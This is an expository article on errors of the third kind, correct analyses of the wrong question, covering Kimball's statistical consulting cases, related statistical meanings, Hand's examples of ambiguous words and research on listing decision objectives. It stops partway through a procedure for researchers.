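# Errors of the Third Kind: Solving the Wrong Problem Precisely

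## What an error of the third kind is

An error of the third kind, or Type III error, occurs when a sound analysis gives the right answer to the wrong question. The statistician Allyn Kimball defined it this way in 1957, in an article about statisticians who advise other scientists, and writers on management and decision-making took up the idea in the 1970s. The error can happen wherever people have to turn a practical concern into a question precise enough to answer. One such field is AI alignment, research on making AI systems, including those more capable than people, pursue what their developers and users intend.

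The numbering starts from two errors in statistical testing. A significance test begins with a null hypothesis, usually that some effect or difference does not exist, and the researcher rejects it when the data would be too surprising if it were true. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a Type I error, and failing to reject a false one is a Type II error. *Accounting for Errors When Using Systems Approaches* (Adams and Hester, 2013) gives the example of a medical test whose null hypothesis is that a person does not have a disease. In a Type I error, the test shows a disease the person does not have, and in a Type II error, it misses a disease the person has.

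Now suppose the test makes neither mistake. A man who caught a virus three weeks ago takes a very sensitive test before visiting his grandmother. The test correctly detects traces of the virus, so he stays at home, although he stopped being infectious some time ago. He wanted to know whether he could infect her, but the test showed only whether any of the virus was still in his body.

The substantive question is what the person with the problem wants to know, in the terms of their own subject. In this case, it is whether the man could infect her. The formal question is the exact question that a given analysis, experiment or proof answers, which here is whether the sample contains traces of the virus. A formulation is a way of turning a substantive question into a formal one. The man's formulation used a trace of virus as a proxy for infectiousness, meaning something measurable that stands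 in for what one cares about. Three weeks after infection, it was a poor proxy.

Error rates apply only to the formal question. Rubin (2024), in *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated*, describes a study in which female participants reported more positive attitudes to ice cream than male participants did, with a p-value of .009. With the usual 5% threshold, the researcher would reject a true hypothesis of no difference in 5% of a long run of random samples, if sampling error were the only thing that could go wrong. That rate does not cover the claim that women in general like ice cream more than men do. This claim can be wrong because the study recruited unusual people or because the questionnaire measured politeness, and no significance threshold limits the chance of either. The probability of wrongly rejecting a substantive null hypothesis may therefore be considerably greater than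 the Type I error rate, as *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) states explicitly.

Rubin draws this distinction while arguing that p-hacking, or trying analyses until one comes out significant, does not usually raise Type I error rates. That claim is disputed, but the distinction doesn't depend on it. The distinction is also old. Rubin quotes Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed the theory of the two errors, conceding in 1928 that an investigator can very rarely put all the reasons for accepting or rejecting a hypothesis into numbers.

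### Kimball's definition

In *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, Kimball (1957) defined a statistician's error of the third kind as "giving the right answer to the wrong problem", a definition he called "simple and almost ludicrous". He thought consultants usually answer the researcher's question correctly, but that the question often has little bearing on the researcher's real problem. He blamed this on poor communication between the two. His definition deliberately excludes wrong answers to the wrong problem, even those that happen to solve the real one, a possibility he raised half jokingly but which can occur.

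Kimball took it for granted that there was a real problem, because his clients had one. But a problem is wrong only relative to a purpose, meaning the decision or further work that the answer is meant to serve. An epidemiologist who wants to know how many people caught the virus this month could use the same test result that misled the grandson. Two people with different purposes can look at one analysis, disagree about whether anyone made an error, and both be right.

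People also disagree about the problem when they share a client. *Problem Defining and the Consulting Process*, an article on business consultants, describes an industrial engineer who traces a company's trouble to the flow of work materials, where a different specialist would trace it to the structure of the organization. The company's purpose alone does not settle the dispute, because whether rearranging the factory floor would help is a question of fact. But until the company decides what it wants to improve, nobody can call either diagnosis a mistake.

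### Why the probability resists measurement

The management scholar Ian Mitroff and his colleagues wanted to quantify the mistake Kimball had described. Mitroff and Betz (1972), in *Dialectical Decision Theory*, proposed a method for making it less likely that a decision maker solves the wrong problem instead of the right one. Mitroff and Featheringham (1974), in *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, then defined E<sub>III</sub> as the probability that someone has solved the wrong problem when they should have solved the right one. They start from a set of basic representations of a problem and trace how the value of a given state of affairs changes from one representation to another. They show that E<sub>III</sub> can take the form of a constrained maximization.

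In *Psychological Assumptions, Experimentation, and Real World Problems*, Mitroff and Bonoma (1978) explain what goes into the number. A decision maker considers two opposed viewpoints on the same problem and reacts to the assumptions behind each. The calculation then gives that person's probability that one viewpoint is false, given an initial belief that the other is true. Mitroff and Bonoma put quotation marks around "objective" when they call the criterion that, and they acknowledge that its inputs are the decision maker's own feelings, attitudes and beliefs. The number can therefore show someone what their beliefs imply about the two viewpoints being considered, but not that either is right.

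That is a long way from a Type I error rate. A statistician can calculate a Type I error rate because the null hypothesis specifies how samples would behave if it were true. A comparable calculation for E<sub>III</sub> would need a list of every problem one might have solved, with the right one marked, and nobody has such a list. (Anyone who did would simply solve the marked problem.)

Working from a short list of candidates doesn't get around this. Suppose a team writes down four formulations, assumes that exactly one of them is right, and gives its favourite a 60% chance. The probability that the favourite is the wrong problem is then 40%. Now allow a chance $q$ that the right formulation is missing from the list. The probability of error becomes

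$$1 - 0.6\,(1 - q),$$

which is 46% if $q$ is one in ten and 70% if $q$ is one half. The team has no data on $q$, because the missing formulation is one that it did not think of.

Counting past errors is not much better. Kimball pointed out that errors of the third kind become known only when somebody corrects them, and he supposed that for each corrected error there must be many that nobody hears about. His guess is sensible, but the record of corrected errors can't confirm it, because that record would look the same if uncorrected errors were rare.

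The probability of a Type III error can be useful even without a value, which Adams and Hester admit may be hard to estimate. They divide work on a problem into formulation, analysis and solution, and place the Type III error in the first stage and the Type I and Type II errors in the second. Mitroff and Bonoma similarly call defining a problem "strategic" and finding the best solution to an already well-defined one "tactical". Because the stages come one after another, an early failure limits what the later stages can achieve. If a team has a 30% chance of formulating the wrong problem, no improvement in its analysis can raise its chance of solving the right one above 70%.

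### Other errors with the same name

Statisticians have also used "Type III error" for several mistakes unrelated to a client's real problem. Nine years before Kimball, Mosteller (1948), in *A k-Sample Slippage Test for an Extreme Population*, devised a test of whether one of $k$ populations has slipped to the right of the rest, meaning that it tends to produce larger values. The researcher takes the sample with the largest observation and counts the number $r$ of its observations that exceed every observation in the other samples. If the populations are identical and the samples are large and equal in size, the probability of a count of $r$ or more is about $k^{1-r}$. With five samples, a count of three is enough for significance at the 5% level, since $5^{-2}$ is 0.04.

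Suppose the researcher gets that count from population B and rejects the hypothesis that all five are alike. The populations do differ, but D is the one furthest to the right. The researcher has correctly rejected the hypothesis for the wrong reason, and Mosteller called this an error of the third kind.

In the psychologist Henry Kaiser's version, called directional error, a researcher correctly finds that two things differ but gets wrong which is larger. *Controlling Type III Errors* dates this version to 1960. *AdaStop* (2023), a paper on comparing AI agents that learn by trial and error, explains how this happens. The usual two-sided test compares the hypotheses "equal" and "not equal". After rejecting "equal", researchers report whichever had the higher average as the winner, although neither hypothesis specified a direction.

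Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic (2019), in *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval*, measured how often a significant difference between two search systems points the wrong way. They fitted statistical models to the scores of real systems and used them to simulate scores on new search topics, so they knew which system was truly better and by how much. In one setting, the better system led by 0.01 on average precision, a quality score that runs from 0 to 1, and each simulated experiment used 50 topics. A t-test at the 5% level found a significant difference in 9.47% of comparisons. In 0.69% of all comparisons, the difference was significant but favored the worse system, so about 7.3% of the significant results were in the wrong direction.

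The choice of denominator accounts for much of the difference between this result and the usual view of directional error. *AdaStop* describes the error as often negligible. *Visual tests using several safe confidence intervals* (2025) notes that people often assume it is too small to matter, then proves that, for its own tests, an upper limit on the error shrinks quickly as data accumulate. A rate of 0.69% fits both descriptions, but someone who acts only on significant results needs the 7.3%. That rate is higher because a true lead of 0.01 is tiny compared with the noise between topics, so the test seldom detects it, and the significant results it does produce depend heavily on luck. Some statisticians now call a directional error a Type S error, for "sign", which is less confusing. Average precision is a proxy for whether people find what they are looking for, so an experiment could get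 the direction right and still commit Kimball's error.

Davidov (2026), in *Safe hypotheses testing with application to order restricted inference*, uses the name for rejecting a null hypothesis when neither it nor the alternative is true. In order-restricted inference, researchers make a test more sensitive by assuming an ordering, for example that the response to a drug never falls as the dose rises. The null hypothesis might be that three doses have the same average effect, and the alternative that the effect rises somewhere and never falls. If the true averages are 1, 4 and 2, both hypotheses are false. With groups of equal size, the standard test still rejects the null hypothesis with a probability that approaches certainty as the sample grows, and a researcher who trusts the set-up wrongly concludes that a higher dose is never worse. To catch this mistake, Davidov adds a second test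 that checks whether the data are consistent with at least one of the two hypotheses. Rubin uses "Type III error" similarly, for cases in which neither statistical model describes the data adequately.

This comes close to Kimball's error, because the researcher has posed a formal question whose two permitted answers are both false. But the data can expose this mistake, whereas no further test of the grandson's sample would have shown him that he was asking about the wrong thing. One use of the term in public health is closer still. *Interpretational errors in statistical causal inference* (2023) recounts how it is applied to studies that estimate a causal quantity other than the one in the scientific question.

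Later writers have extended the list of errors. Adams and Hester count six kinds, and Meckler and Boal (2020) count seven in *Decision errors, organizational iatrogenesis, and errors of the seventh kind*. Prajzner (2025), in *Beyond False Positives and Negatives*, credits Kimball with a fourth kind that does not appear in Kimball's article. In what follows, "error of the third kind" and "Type III error" mean a right answer to the wrong problem, and any other statistical sense has its own name, such as "directional error".

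## How a correct analysis comes to answer the wrong question

Kimball worked at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and took most of his examples from his experience advising researchers, mainly biologists. He admitted that some of the mistakes might be his own. In his first three examples, a statistician gave sound advice on the question as he understood it.

### Kimball's cases

An engineer studying corrosion wanted to know the size distribution of some particles. He was willing to assume a normal distribution, but he could not measure particles with diameters below 0.7. He showed a statistician 19 numbers, from 25.6 down to 0.7, and asked how to estimate the mean and variance when the smallest values are missing. The statistician was busy, so he handed over a reprint on truncated normal distributions, which dealt with that question.

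But the 19 numbers were diameters fixed by the times of the engineer's readings, not a sample of particles. The engineer had used sedimentation, which means mixing the particles into a liquid and measuring how the concentration at a fixed level falls as they settle. Larger particles sink faster, so Stokes' law converts the time of each reading into a diameter, and the reading gives the percentage of particles larger than that diameter. These percentages were the random quantities, and they were not on the list. The engineer needed a method for fitting a curve to percentages at fixed cut-offs, such as probit analysis. With such a method, the missing small sizes only make the estimates less precise.

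He discovered the mistake because one of the statistics he calculated fell far outside the range of a table in the reprint. The numbers were probably too spread out for a normal distribution with its left side cut off. The standard deviation of such a distribution is always smaller than the distance from the cut-off to its mean, but the engineer's numbers have a standard deviation of 5.6 and a mean of 3.5, which is only 2.8 above the cut-off. Another sign of the mistake required no calculation. The last ten numbers go from 1.6 to 0.7 in steps of exactly 0.1, which would hardly ever happen with real particles.

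In the second case, a geneticist wanted to compare how strongly gamma rays and neutrons cause mutations. Earlier experiments had shown that mutations increase linearly with dose, so he planned to compare the slopes of two lines. His gamma rays came from radioactive cobalt and were essentially pure, but his neutrons came from a cyclotron, and gamma rays made up about 7% of that dose. He told a newly qualified statistician that he had "corrected" for this and asked for the two slopes and a test of the difference. The statistician fitted the lines and ran the test.

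The geneticist's correction consisted of reducing the neutron dose by 7%. He had left the mutation counts alone, so they still included the mutations that the gamma rays had caused. Let $w$ be the total cyclotron dose, and let $b_\gamma$ and $b_n$ be the true slopes for gamma rays and neutrons. The proportion of mutations is then

$$u = a + b_\gamma(0.07w) + b_n(0.93w).$$

The statistician fitted a line to $u$ against the corrected dose, $v = 0.93w$. The slope of that line is

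$$b_n + \frac{0.07}{0.93}\,b_\gamma \approx b_n + 0.075\,b_\gamma.$$

His neutron slope was therefore too high by about 7.5% of the gamma slope. If neutrons were ten times as effective as gamma rays, this would hardly matter. If the two were equally effective, the analysis would make neutrons appear 7.5% more effective, and a large enough experiment would make that difference statistically significant. The later analysis fitted both experiments together, using the gamma experiment to estimate how much of the cyclotron's effect came from gamma rays.

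The statistician's slope correctly described what this particular beam does per unit of neutron dose, but the geneticist wanted the effect of neutrons alone. Nothing in the output would have alerted either of them, because the contaminated data still follow a straight line. Kimball doesn't explain how the error came to light, but he points out that one question about the "correction" would have exposed it.

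The third error happened when a researcher who had calculated two correlation coefficients telephoned a statistician friend to ask how to test whether the true correlations were equal. The friend told him about the z-transformation, which converts each correlation $r$ into $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$, a value whose sampling error depends almost entirely on the sample size. The usual test for comparing two transformed correlations assumes that they are independent, as they would be if they came from two separate groups of people.

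Some time later the two men met at a seminar, and the researcher thanked his friend for the advice. As they talked, the statistician learned that both correlations came from the same $N$ observations. One was between $x$ and $z$, and the other between $y$ and $z$. The researcher needed a test by Harold Hotelling that also uses the correlation between $x$ and $y$:

$$t = (r_{xz} - r_{yz})\sqrt{\frac{(N-3)(1+r_{xy})}{2D}},$$

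where $D = 1 - r_{xz}^2 - r_{yz}^2 - r_{xy}^2 + 2r_{xz}r_{yz}r_{xy}$.

The choice of statistical test can change the conclusion. Suppose 103 students take two entrance tests and a final exam. The entrance tests correlate 0.5 and 0.4 with the exam, and 0.9 with each other. The telephone advice gives a difference of 0.9 standard errors, which is no evidence that one entrance test predicts the exam result better than the other. Hotelling's $t$ is 2.6, which is significant at the 5% level.

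Kimball's fourth case is an "error of omission". A geneticist was testing whether two genetic markers in a virus recombine independently. He mentioned in passing that he had a second, larger batch of data in which he hadn't counted every type of offspring. The statistician ignored the remark, analyzed the complete batch correctly and got an inconclusive result. But the geneticist had left out only the most common type, about 90% of the offspring, which carries little information about independence. When he later asked about the second batch, the statistician found a way to combine the two and got a conclusive result. Kimball concedes that the first analysis answered the right problem correctly, though not in the best way, so by his own definition it wasn't an error of the third kind, although it had the same cause.

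### His diagnosis and remedy

The poor communication that Kimball blamed had causes on both sides. A researcher may think the statistician knows too little about the subject to follow a full explanation, or may know a little statistics and feel able to state the question unaided. Some researchers haven't worked out their own ideas yet, and some don't want to take up too much time. The statistician fails to learn enough about the problem to advise on it. Kimball held the statistician mainly responsible for the neutron error, and both men responsible for the telephone one.

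This fits his cases well, because each client had the missing fact and would presumably have supplied it if asked. In the published discussion of Hand's *Deconstructing Statistical Questions* (1994), the statistician John Nelder described a conversation that went better. A doctor asked him how to fit a skewed distribution to data truncated at both ends. Nelder asked why the data were truncated, and the doctor replied that the missing people were abnormal. Nelder put them back and took logarithms, and a normal distribution then fitted the whole range. The doctor's request was much like the engineer's, and Nelder needed only one question to replace it with an easier problem.

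Asking the client questions works less well when the client has no settled objective. Hunter (1981), in *The Practice of Statistics*, recalls asking two investigators who had worked together for some time what their project was for. They discovered that they disagreed and argued for 45 minutes while he listened. Then they reached agreement, told him he had been most helpful, and left. Before the argument they had no shared purpose to communicate, and any analysis would have suited at most one of them.

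Kimball proposed supervised practice as a remedy. He considered a compulsory year's internship followed by a licensing exam, as in medicine, but thought it unworkable. Teacher training seemed to him a better model, because trainees learn by teaching under an experienced colleague. He thought statistics students should likewise "learn to consult by consulting", ideally away from campus with a group in government or industry. Sitting in on a professor's consultations helped somewhat, in his view, but students who only watch never learn to cope on their own.

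The University of Wisconsin adopted a partial version of this in 1971. Hunter describes a master's examination in which students receive messy, realistic problems, submit written reports a week later and then defend them orally. He reports favorable results, but on one problem, which compared three methods of measuring the area under peaks on a chart from a chemical instrument, the examiners noticed that the students could not explain even roughly what the methods were. Like Kimball's statisticians, the students had analyzed the numbers without finding out where the numbers came from.

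Neither Kimball nor Hunter tested whether students trained this way later make fewer errors of the third kind, and most courses have not tried such training. *Aspects of statistical consulting not taught by academia* (2019) divides a statistician's work into five steps, from formulating the problem to presenting conclusions, and notes that typical courses cover only the third, the analysis.

### Errors that nobody corrects

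Kimball's examples can't show how common the error is, because they are all errors that someone corrected. If each error has a chance $c$ of being discovered, three known cases suggest about $3/c$ errors in all, which is six if $c$ is 1/2 and 300 if $c$ is 1/100. The cases can't be used to estimate $c$, and Kimball doesn't say how many consultations they came from.

The cases are also unrepresentative of the errors people make. The engineer's mistake surfaced because it made the calculation break down, and the telephone mistake surfaced because two people happened to attend the same seminar. An error that produces plausible results for a client who never comes back would not appear in such a collection.

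This kind of error can last for years. In *Deluded data science* (2026), an article in Significance, David Hand describes how medical researchers used the correlation coefficient to judge whether a new measurement method agreed with the standard one. Correlation can't show agreement, because it stays the same when all of one method's readings are multiplied by a positive constant or shifted by a fixed amount. A blood pressure monitor that always read double would correlate perfectly with an accurate one. No calculation fails when researchers make this mistake, and it had become almost universal by 1986, when Martin Bland and Douglas Altman criticized it. They found the error by asking what correlation measures, a check that works even when nothing has visibly gone wrong.

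### One word with two exact meanings

In 1994, Hand argued that much statistical work takes a superficial view of what the client wants to know. Two of his examples complement Kimball's because nobody in them withholds anything. Everyone has all the data, and the ambiguity is in an ordinary word.

The first is "efficient". An English and a French researcher want to know which of two types of car is more fuel-efficient, and they have measurements on two cars of each type. The English researcher uses miles per gallon, and the French researcher uses gallons per mile (in place of the metric equivalent).

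| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Better type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles per gallon, each car | 1 and 4 | 2 and 2 | |
| Average miles per gallon | 2.5 | 2.0 | Type 1 |
| Gallons per mile, each car | 1 and 0.25 | 0.5 and 0.5 | |
| Average gallons per mile | 0.625 | 0.5 | Type 2 |

Both averages are correct. If you put one gallon in each car, the type 1 cars cover five miles between them and the type 2 cars cover four. If you send each car on a one-mile trip, the type 1 cars burn 1.25 gallons and the type 2 cars burn one. The reversal happens because the less efficient type 1 car uses so much fuel per mile that it dominates the French average. Hand leans toward gallons per mile, since people usually want to know how much fuel a particular journey will take.

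M. C. Jones, a colleague of Hand's, suggested using the geometric mean, the square root of the two values multiplied together. It is 2 miles per gallon for both types, and they also tie if fuel use is measured in gallons per mile. Hand replied that this merely answers yet another question. I think he was right for this example, because a driver who has to get both cars to work would still burn more fuel with type 1. A method may therefore make two researchers agree by answering a question neither of them asked.

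The cars are imaginary and very inefficient, but the same confusion affects real buyers. *Gasoline Vehicles*, a US government guide to fuel labels, notes that going from 10 to 15 miles per gallon saves about 33 gallons over 1,000 miles, while going from 30 to 35 saves only about 5. The US environmental regulator, the EPA, updated the label for model year 2013, and this version includes the fuel needed to drive 100 miles.

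The second word is "interact". George Brown and Tirril Harris surveyed women in south-east London to find out who developed depression over a year. They concluded that a severe life event and the lack of an intimate relationship interact, so that the event does more harm to women without such a relationship. Tennant and Bebbington (1978) used the same data in *The social causation of depression* and concluded that the two factors act independently.

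| | Depressed after a severe event | Depressed without one | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intimate relationship | 24 of 76 (31.6%) | 2 of 62 (3.2%) | 28.4 points | 9.8 |
| Intimate relationship | 10 of 88 (11.4%) | 2 of 193 (1.0%) | 10.3 points | 11.0 |

Brown and Harris compared the differences, which are far apart. Tennant and Bebbington compared the ratios, which are close. (Hand gives the first ratio as 10.7 because he divided proportions that he had already rounded to 0.32 and 0.03. The raw counts give 9.8, which makes the match slightly worse but doesn't change the argument.)

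Some such conflict was unavoidable. Suppose the risk is $p$ with neither factor, $p+a$ with one and $p+b$ with the other. If there is no interaction in the differences, the risk with both is $p+a+b$. For there to be no interaction in the ratios either, we would need

$$p(p+a+b) = (p+a)(p+b).$$

The right side exceeds the left by $ab$, so the two sides are equal only if one of the factors has no effect. VanderWeele and Knol (2014) explain in *A Tutorial on Interaction* that if two factors both affect an outcome, they must interact on at least one of the two scales. Asking whether they interact therefore reveals little unless the question specifies a scale.

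The purpose of an analysis can settle which scale to use. VanderWeele and Knol imagine a drug that raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in people with one genotype and from 4% to 10% in people with another. The ratio is 2.5 in both groups, but it still matters who gets the drug, because 100 doses would cure three extra people in the first group and six in the second. The same reasoning applies to the London data if the severe events caused the depression. Preventing such an event for 100 women without an intimate relationship would avert about 28 cases, compared with about 10 for 100 women with one, so anyone deciding where to offer help needs the risk differences.

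In 1994, Hand presumed that one of the two teams had reached a mistaken conclusion, because both wanted to answer the same scientific question. In *Deluded data science* he allows that both may have been right if their questions differed, "or perhaps neither". The ambiguity became visible only because two teams analyzed the same data differently. Hand remarked that researchers don't normally run both analyses, and the statistician John Tukey replied that this was deeply regrettable. Hand answered that the number of possible analyses is unlimited, so someone still has to decide which is appropriate.

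### When one side is simply wrong

Nelder did not accept that the depression dispute was only about the question. He called the additive model, which underlies Brown and Harris's comparison of differences, "simply wrong". Because it adds a fixed amount of risk for each factor, it can produce negative probabilities. It also needs an interaction term that the multiplicative model does not, so the multiplicative model describes the data more simply. Everitt and Smith (1979), in *Interactions in contingency tables*, had also noted that the multiplicative description is simpler, but thought there could be no final answer about which model is correct.

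Nelder's first argument is sound in general but matters little for this table. Once the additive model includes its interaction term, it reproduces the four observed proportions exactly, and none of them is negative. Multiplying risks can also give impossible results, since a product can exceed one. Jones raised a related worry about ratios. If you count the women who stayed well instead of those who became depressed, the two ratios are 0.71 and 0.90, which look less alike. He preferred odds ratios, which are 13.8 and 12.2 here and simply become their reciprocals when you switch from illness to health.

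The simplicity argument rests on little data. Each ratio depends on only two women who became depressed without a severe event, and a third such woman in the top row would have cut 9.8 to 6.5. A standard 95% interval for the first ratio divided by the second runs from about 0.1 to 7. The survey's failure to show an interaction in the ratios therefore doesn't rule one out. The gap of 18 points between the two differences is better established, with an interval from about 5 to 31 points.

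More recent advice also gives simplicity less weight. In *Interaction in Theory and in Practice*, Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) state that data and model fit cannot determine the appropriate scale. They recommend choosing a scale that fits the study's goals and what researchers know about the underlying mechanism. They also suggest checking both scales, since the evidence about mechanism is often unclear.

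Nelder's broader point holds despite these objections. He separated the analysis, where the statistician looks for a model that describes the data well, from a later "prediction phase", where the researcher's aims determine which quantities to calculate from the model. A model can be wrong whatever the researcher wants to know. Hand found the case against the additive model compelling, but maintained that differences, ratios and odds ratios calculated from the estimated risks answer different questions. These positions are compatible, because a researcher could fit a model that never gives impossible probabilities and still report the differences that a health service needs. Brown and Harris may have chosen a useful quantity but calculated it from a poor model.

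The two sides in a dispute have sometimes asked different questions, but one side may also have assumed something false. Restating that side's purpose would not correct the error, so pointing out that the questions differ may not settle the dispute.

### Warning signs

These signs come from errors that somebody caught, so some other errors will not have them. The cases also don't show how often the same signs appear in sound work. Each sign is a reason to ask another question before going on.

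- The client asks for a technique without saying what the result is for, as the engineer and the telephone caller did.
- The adviser hasn't seen the data or doesn't know how the client collected them.
- Someone has "corrected" the data, removed part of them or dismissed a batch as useless.
- The numbers look wrong for the method, like a "sample" in even steps or a statistic that falls outside a published table.
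- The answer changes when you switch to an equally reasonable unit, average or scale.
- Two people on the same project give different accounts of its objective.

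## Writing down what the answer is for

Kimball's engineer asked how to handle missing particle sizes without explaining what he needed the size distribution for. A researcher can guard against this by writing down the purpose before stating the problem. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney based a method on this order in his 1992 book *Value-Focused Thinking*. He advised people facing a choice to list their objectives first, work out which of these they want for their own sake, and only then look for options. People usually start by asking which of the options in front of them is best.

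### Means and ends

An objective is something a person wants to achieve by making a decision, such as "reduce costs". *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) distinguishes fundamental objectives from means objectives. A fundamental objective, or end, is something the person wants for itself in the situation at hand. A means objective matters only because it helps achieve something else. "Increase my knowledge" is a means for a student who takes a course to get a raise, and an end for one who simply enjoys the subject.

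You can tell them apart by asking why the objective matters. If the answer is another objective, the first one was a means. Dunn retells a story by the management theorist Russell Ackoff, in *Problem Structuring in Public Policy Analysis*, in which nobody asked this question. Tenants of an office building complained about long waits for the elevators, and some threatened to leave. Engineers proposed adding elevators, installing faster ones or routing them by computer, but the manager could not justify the cost of any of these. Then a young assistant suggested putting mirrors in the elevator lobbies. People now had something to look at, and the complaints turned out to have come from boredom.

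Shorter waits were a means of keeping the tenants happy, and mirrors did that for much less money. Dunn concludes that the engineers had made a Type III error. Whether they had depends on why people minded waiting. In his version, the waits were also hurting employees' work, and mirrors didn't make the waits any shorter.

It can be hard to know when to stop asking why. Howard Raiffa, one of the founders of decision analysis, recalls in *Policy Analysis* (1982) hearing a talk on where New York City should put its firehouses. A critic in the audience objected that the real problem was preventing fires, which made it a problem of the city's housing. Others blamed the distribution of income and the economic system. They may all have been right, but an official choosing sites for firehouses can't do much about the economic system. A workable rule is to stop when the next answer is something none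 of the available choices would affect.

Ends are useful for comparing options, and means for thinking of new ones. Someone who scores options on both will count some advantages twice. Suppose a student gives a topic one point for using existing data and another for being quick to finish. If the data matter only because they save time, the student has counted the same benefit twice.

### Raiffa's omission

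Dunn cites Raiffa's 1968 textbook, *Decision Analysis*, as an early description of formulating the wrong problem, but the book gave readers little help in avoiding this mistake. In a memoir also titled *Decision Analysis*, Raiffa (2002) wrote that he had "completely missed the boat". He had been so taken with the mathematics that he ignored how to identify a problem, specify objectives and generate alternatives.

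He already knew that this mattered. In the summer of 1964, the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, invited him to criticize the methods in its reports. He often found that the analysts had paid too little attention to competing objectives and had therefore optimized the wrong thing. Four years later he published a textbook that neglected the same step. This is only one man's recollection, but it suggests that people who can spot the mistake in others' work can still make it themselves.

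### How much people leave out

Not writing down objectives would do little harm if people could recall them whenever needed. Bond and colleagues tested this ability in MBA students. Participants wrote down every objective that mattered to them in a particular decision. They then read a master list of about 30 possible objectives, checked the ones relevant to them, and marked which of these matched something they had already written.

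| | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable participants | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Decision | Choosing an MBA program (already made) | Choosing an MBA program (already made) | Choosing a summer internship (still open) |
| Relevant objectives per person | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Written without help | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Recognized only on the master list | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Share missed | 56% | 54% | 53% |

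The article's abstract puts the share missed at "nearly half", but it was slightly more than half in all three studies. The students choosing internships did no better than the others, even though they had a week to think, a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult other people.

The missing objectives were important. In the internship study, participants rated them 6.8 out of 9 on average, compared with 7.4 for the objectives they had written themselves. In the second study, 35% of participants had not written down the objective they later ranked first.

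However, people remember their most important objectives better than the rest. If forgetting had nothing to do with importance, about 54% of the second group would have missed their top objective. In the first study, people left 56% of all relevant objectives off their own lists, but only 28% of their top five. So "almost as important" fairly describes the average ratings, but it makes people's memories look slightly worse than they are.

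Keeney had seen something similar at Seagate, a disk drive maker that was merging about a dozen acquired firms into a software company. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompting them with questions about customers, shareholders and others, and later sent them their lists to revise. The combined list had 39 specific objectives, and the average executive had mentioned 14 of them, or 36%. When Keeney showed them the combined list, they agreed that it represented what the company wanted. This is weaker evidence than the student experiments, because the executives endorsed the company's list as a group instead of each checking which items mattered to them.

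### Did the master list create the objectives?

Almost anyone who reads "allows me to meet interesting people" will agree that it would be nice, and checking a box takes little effort. Participants may therefore have "recognized" objectives they hardly cared about.

Bond and colleagues took several precautions against this. Participants were anonymous, so they had little reason to try to look thorough. In the second study, each person circled ten objectives and ranked them by email about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had written. Ranking also kept them from calling every objective most important.

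In the internship study, the researchers added two extra items to the ratings. One was a "bogus" objective, mentoring other employees, which was not on the master list and which no participant had mentioned. It scored 2.9 out of 9. The other was a "baseline" objective, improving communication skills, which only five people had checked. It scored 4.7, well below the 6.8 for objectives that people had missed and then recognized. Participants clearly didn't approve of every objective that sounded sensible. But the researchers had picked both items because few or no participants had shown interest in them, so the low scores are not very surprising.

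The share missed also depends on how finely the researchers divided the master list. Because the list mixed means with ends, someone who missed half the items did not necessarily miss half of what they wanted for its own sake.

Better evidence comes from experiments in which people found missing objectives before they saw a master list.

### Which prompts help

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, first studied 20 doctoral students in business who were choosing a dissertation topic. The students wrote 7.25 objectives on average. They then received five headings, such as "professional objectives after graduating", and added another 4.5. They checked 21.9 objectives as relevant on a master list. Their first attempts covered 9.6 of these, and the additions covered 2.9 more. Students who added objectives rated the new ones nearly as important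 as the old ones (7.3 versus 7.7). However, everyone got both the headings and a second attempt, so either could have produced the improvement.

The next experiment gave 158 MBA students only one attempt. Students with headings wrote more objectives on average than those without (12.7 against 9.2), but both groups later recognized an average of 7.9 objectives they had missed. The headings made the lists more detailed but not more complete. A third group started with four sample objectives and did worse, missing an average of 10.8. Psychologists have found a similar effect in memory experiments, where seeing part of a list can make the rest harder to recall. Three of the four samples concerned reputation or rankings, so a more varied set might do less harm.

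In the largest experiment, 295 MBA students listed an average of 6.39 objectives for an internship and then received one of six prompts. Five of the prompts included a warning that people typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives at first, that the missing ones are just as important, and that most people can find more with little extra effort.

| Prompt | Average number added | People who added any |
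|---|---|---|
| Review your list and add any you missed | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, then add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then add any more under four headings | 3.56 | 81% |

When people were simply asked to review their lists, they added almost nothing, because most thought they had finished. With the warning, they added five times as many objectives on average, and asking for nine more added another two. Across all the prompts, participants rated the additions about as highly as their original objectives (7.23 against 7.28). This is the best answer to the worry about the master list, because nobody had suggested these objectives to them. The counts may be somewhat inflated, since a person trying to reach nine could reword an objective already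 on the list.

Bond and colleagues say that category headings and challenges with a warning both work, but the evidence for the challenges is stronger. Using headings with the warning produced only 0.8 more objectives than the warning alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

They had expected headings to help because they thought people stick to a few categories and neglect the others. To support this, they went back to the 62 students in the first 2008 study, sorted each student's objectives into four categories, and ranked the categories by how many objectives each contained. The fullest category averaged 2.60 objectives, compared with 1.84 predicted by their model of random recall, and the emptiest averaged 0.58, compared with a predicted 1.36.

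But ranking the categories afterwards creates a gap like this even when recall is random. Suppose someone has 12 relevant objectives, three in each of four categories, and recalls six at random. The average category will contain 1.5 recalled objectives, but the fullest will contain about 2.4 and the emptiest about 0.6. Most of the reported pattern could therefore come from the ranking. People may still think too narrowly, as 49% of the students in a small survey said they had, but this analysis doesn't show it.

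A larger gap in the evidence is whether a longer list leads to a better choice. Bond and colleagues acknowledged in 2008 that they had no direct evidence that it does, although they cited research on organizations that linked a wider set of criteria to better decisions. They also did not test whether researchers who list their objectives ask better questions. The case for listing objectives rests on how much people forget and how little time it takes to write a list.

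### A procedure for researchers

The first and last steps below apply the method to research questions. The others mostly follow the advice that Bond and colleagues give.

1. Write down the decision or further work that the answer will serve, who will act on it, and when.
2. Before comparing possible questions, list on your own everything you want from the project.
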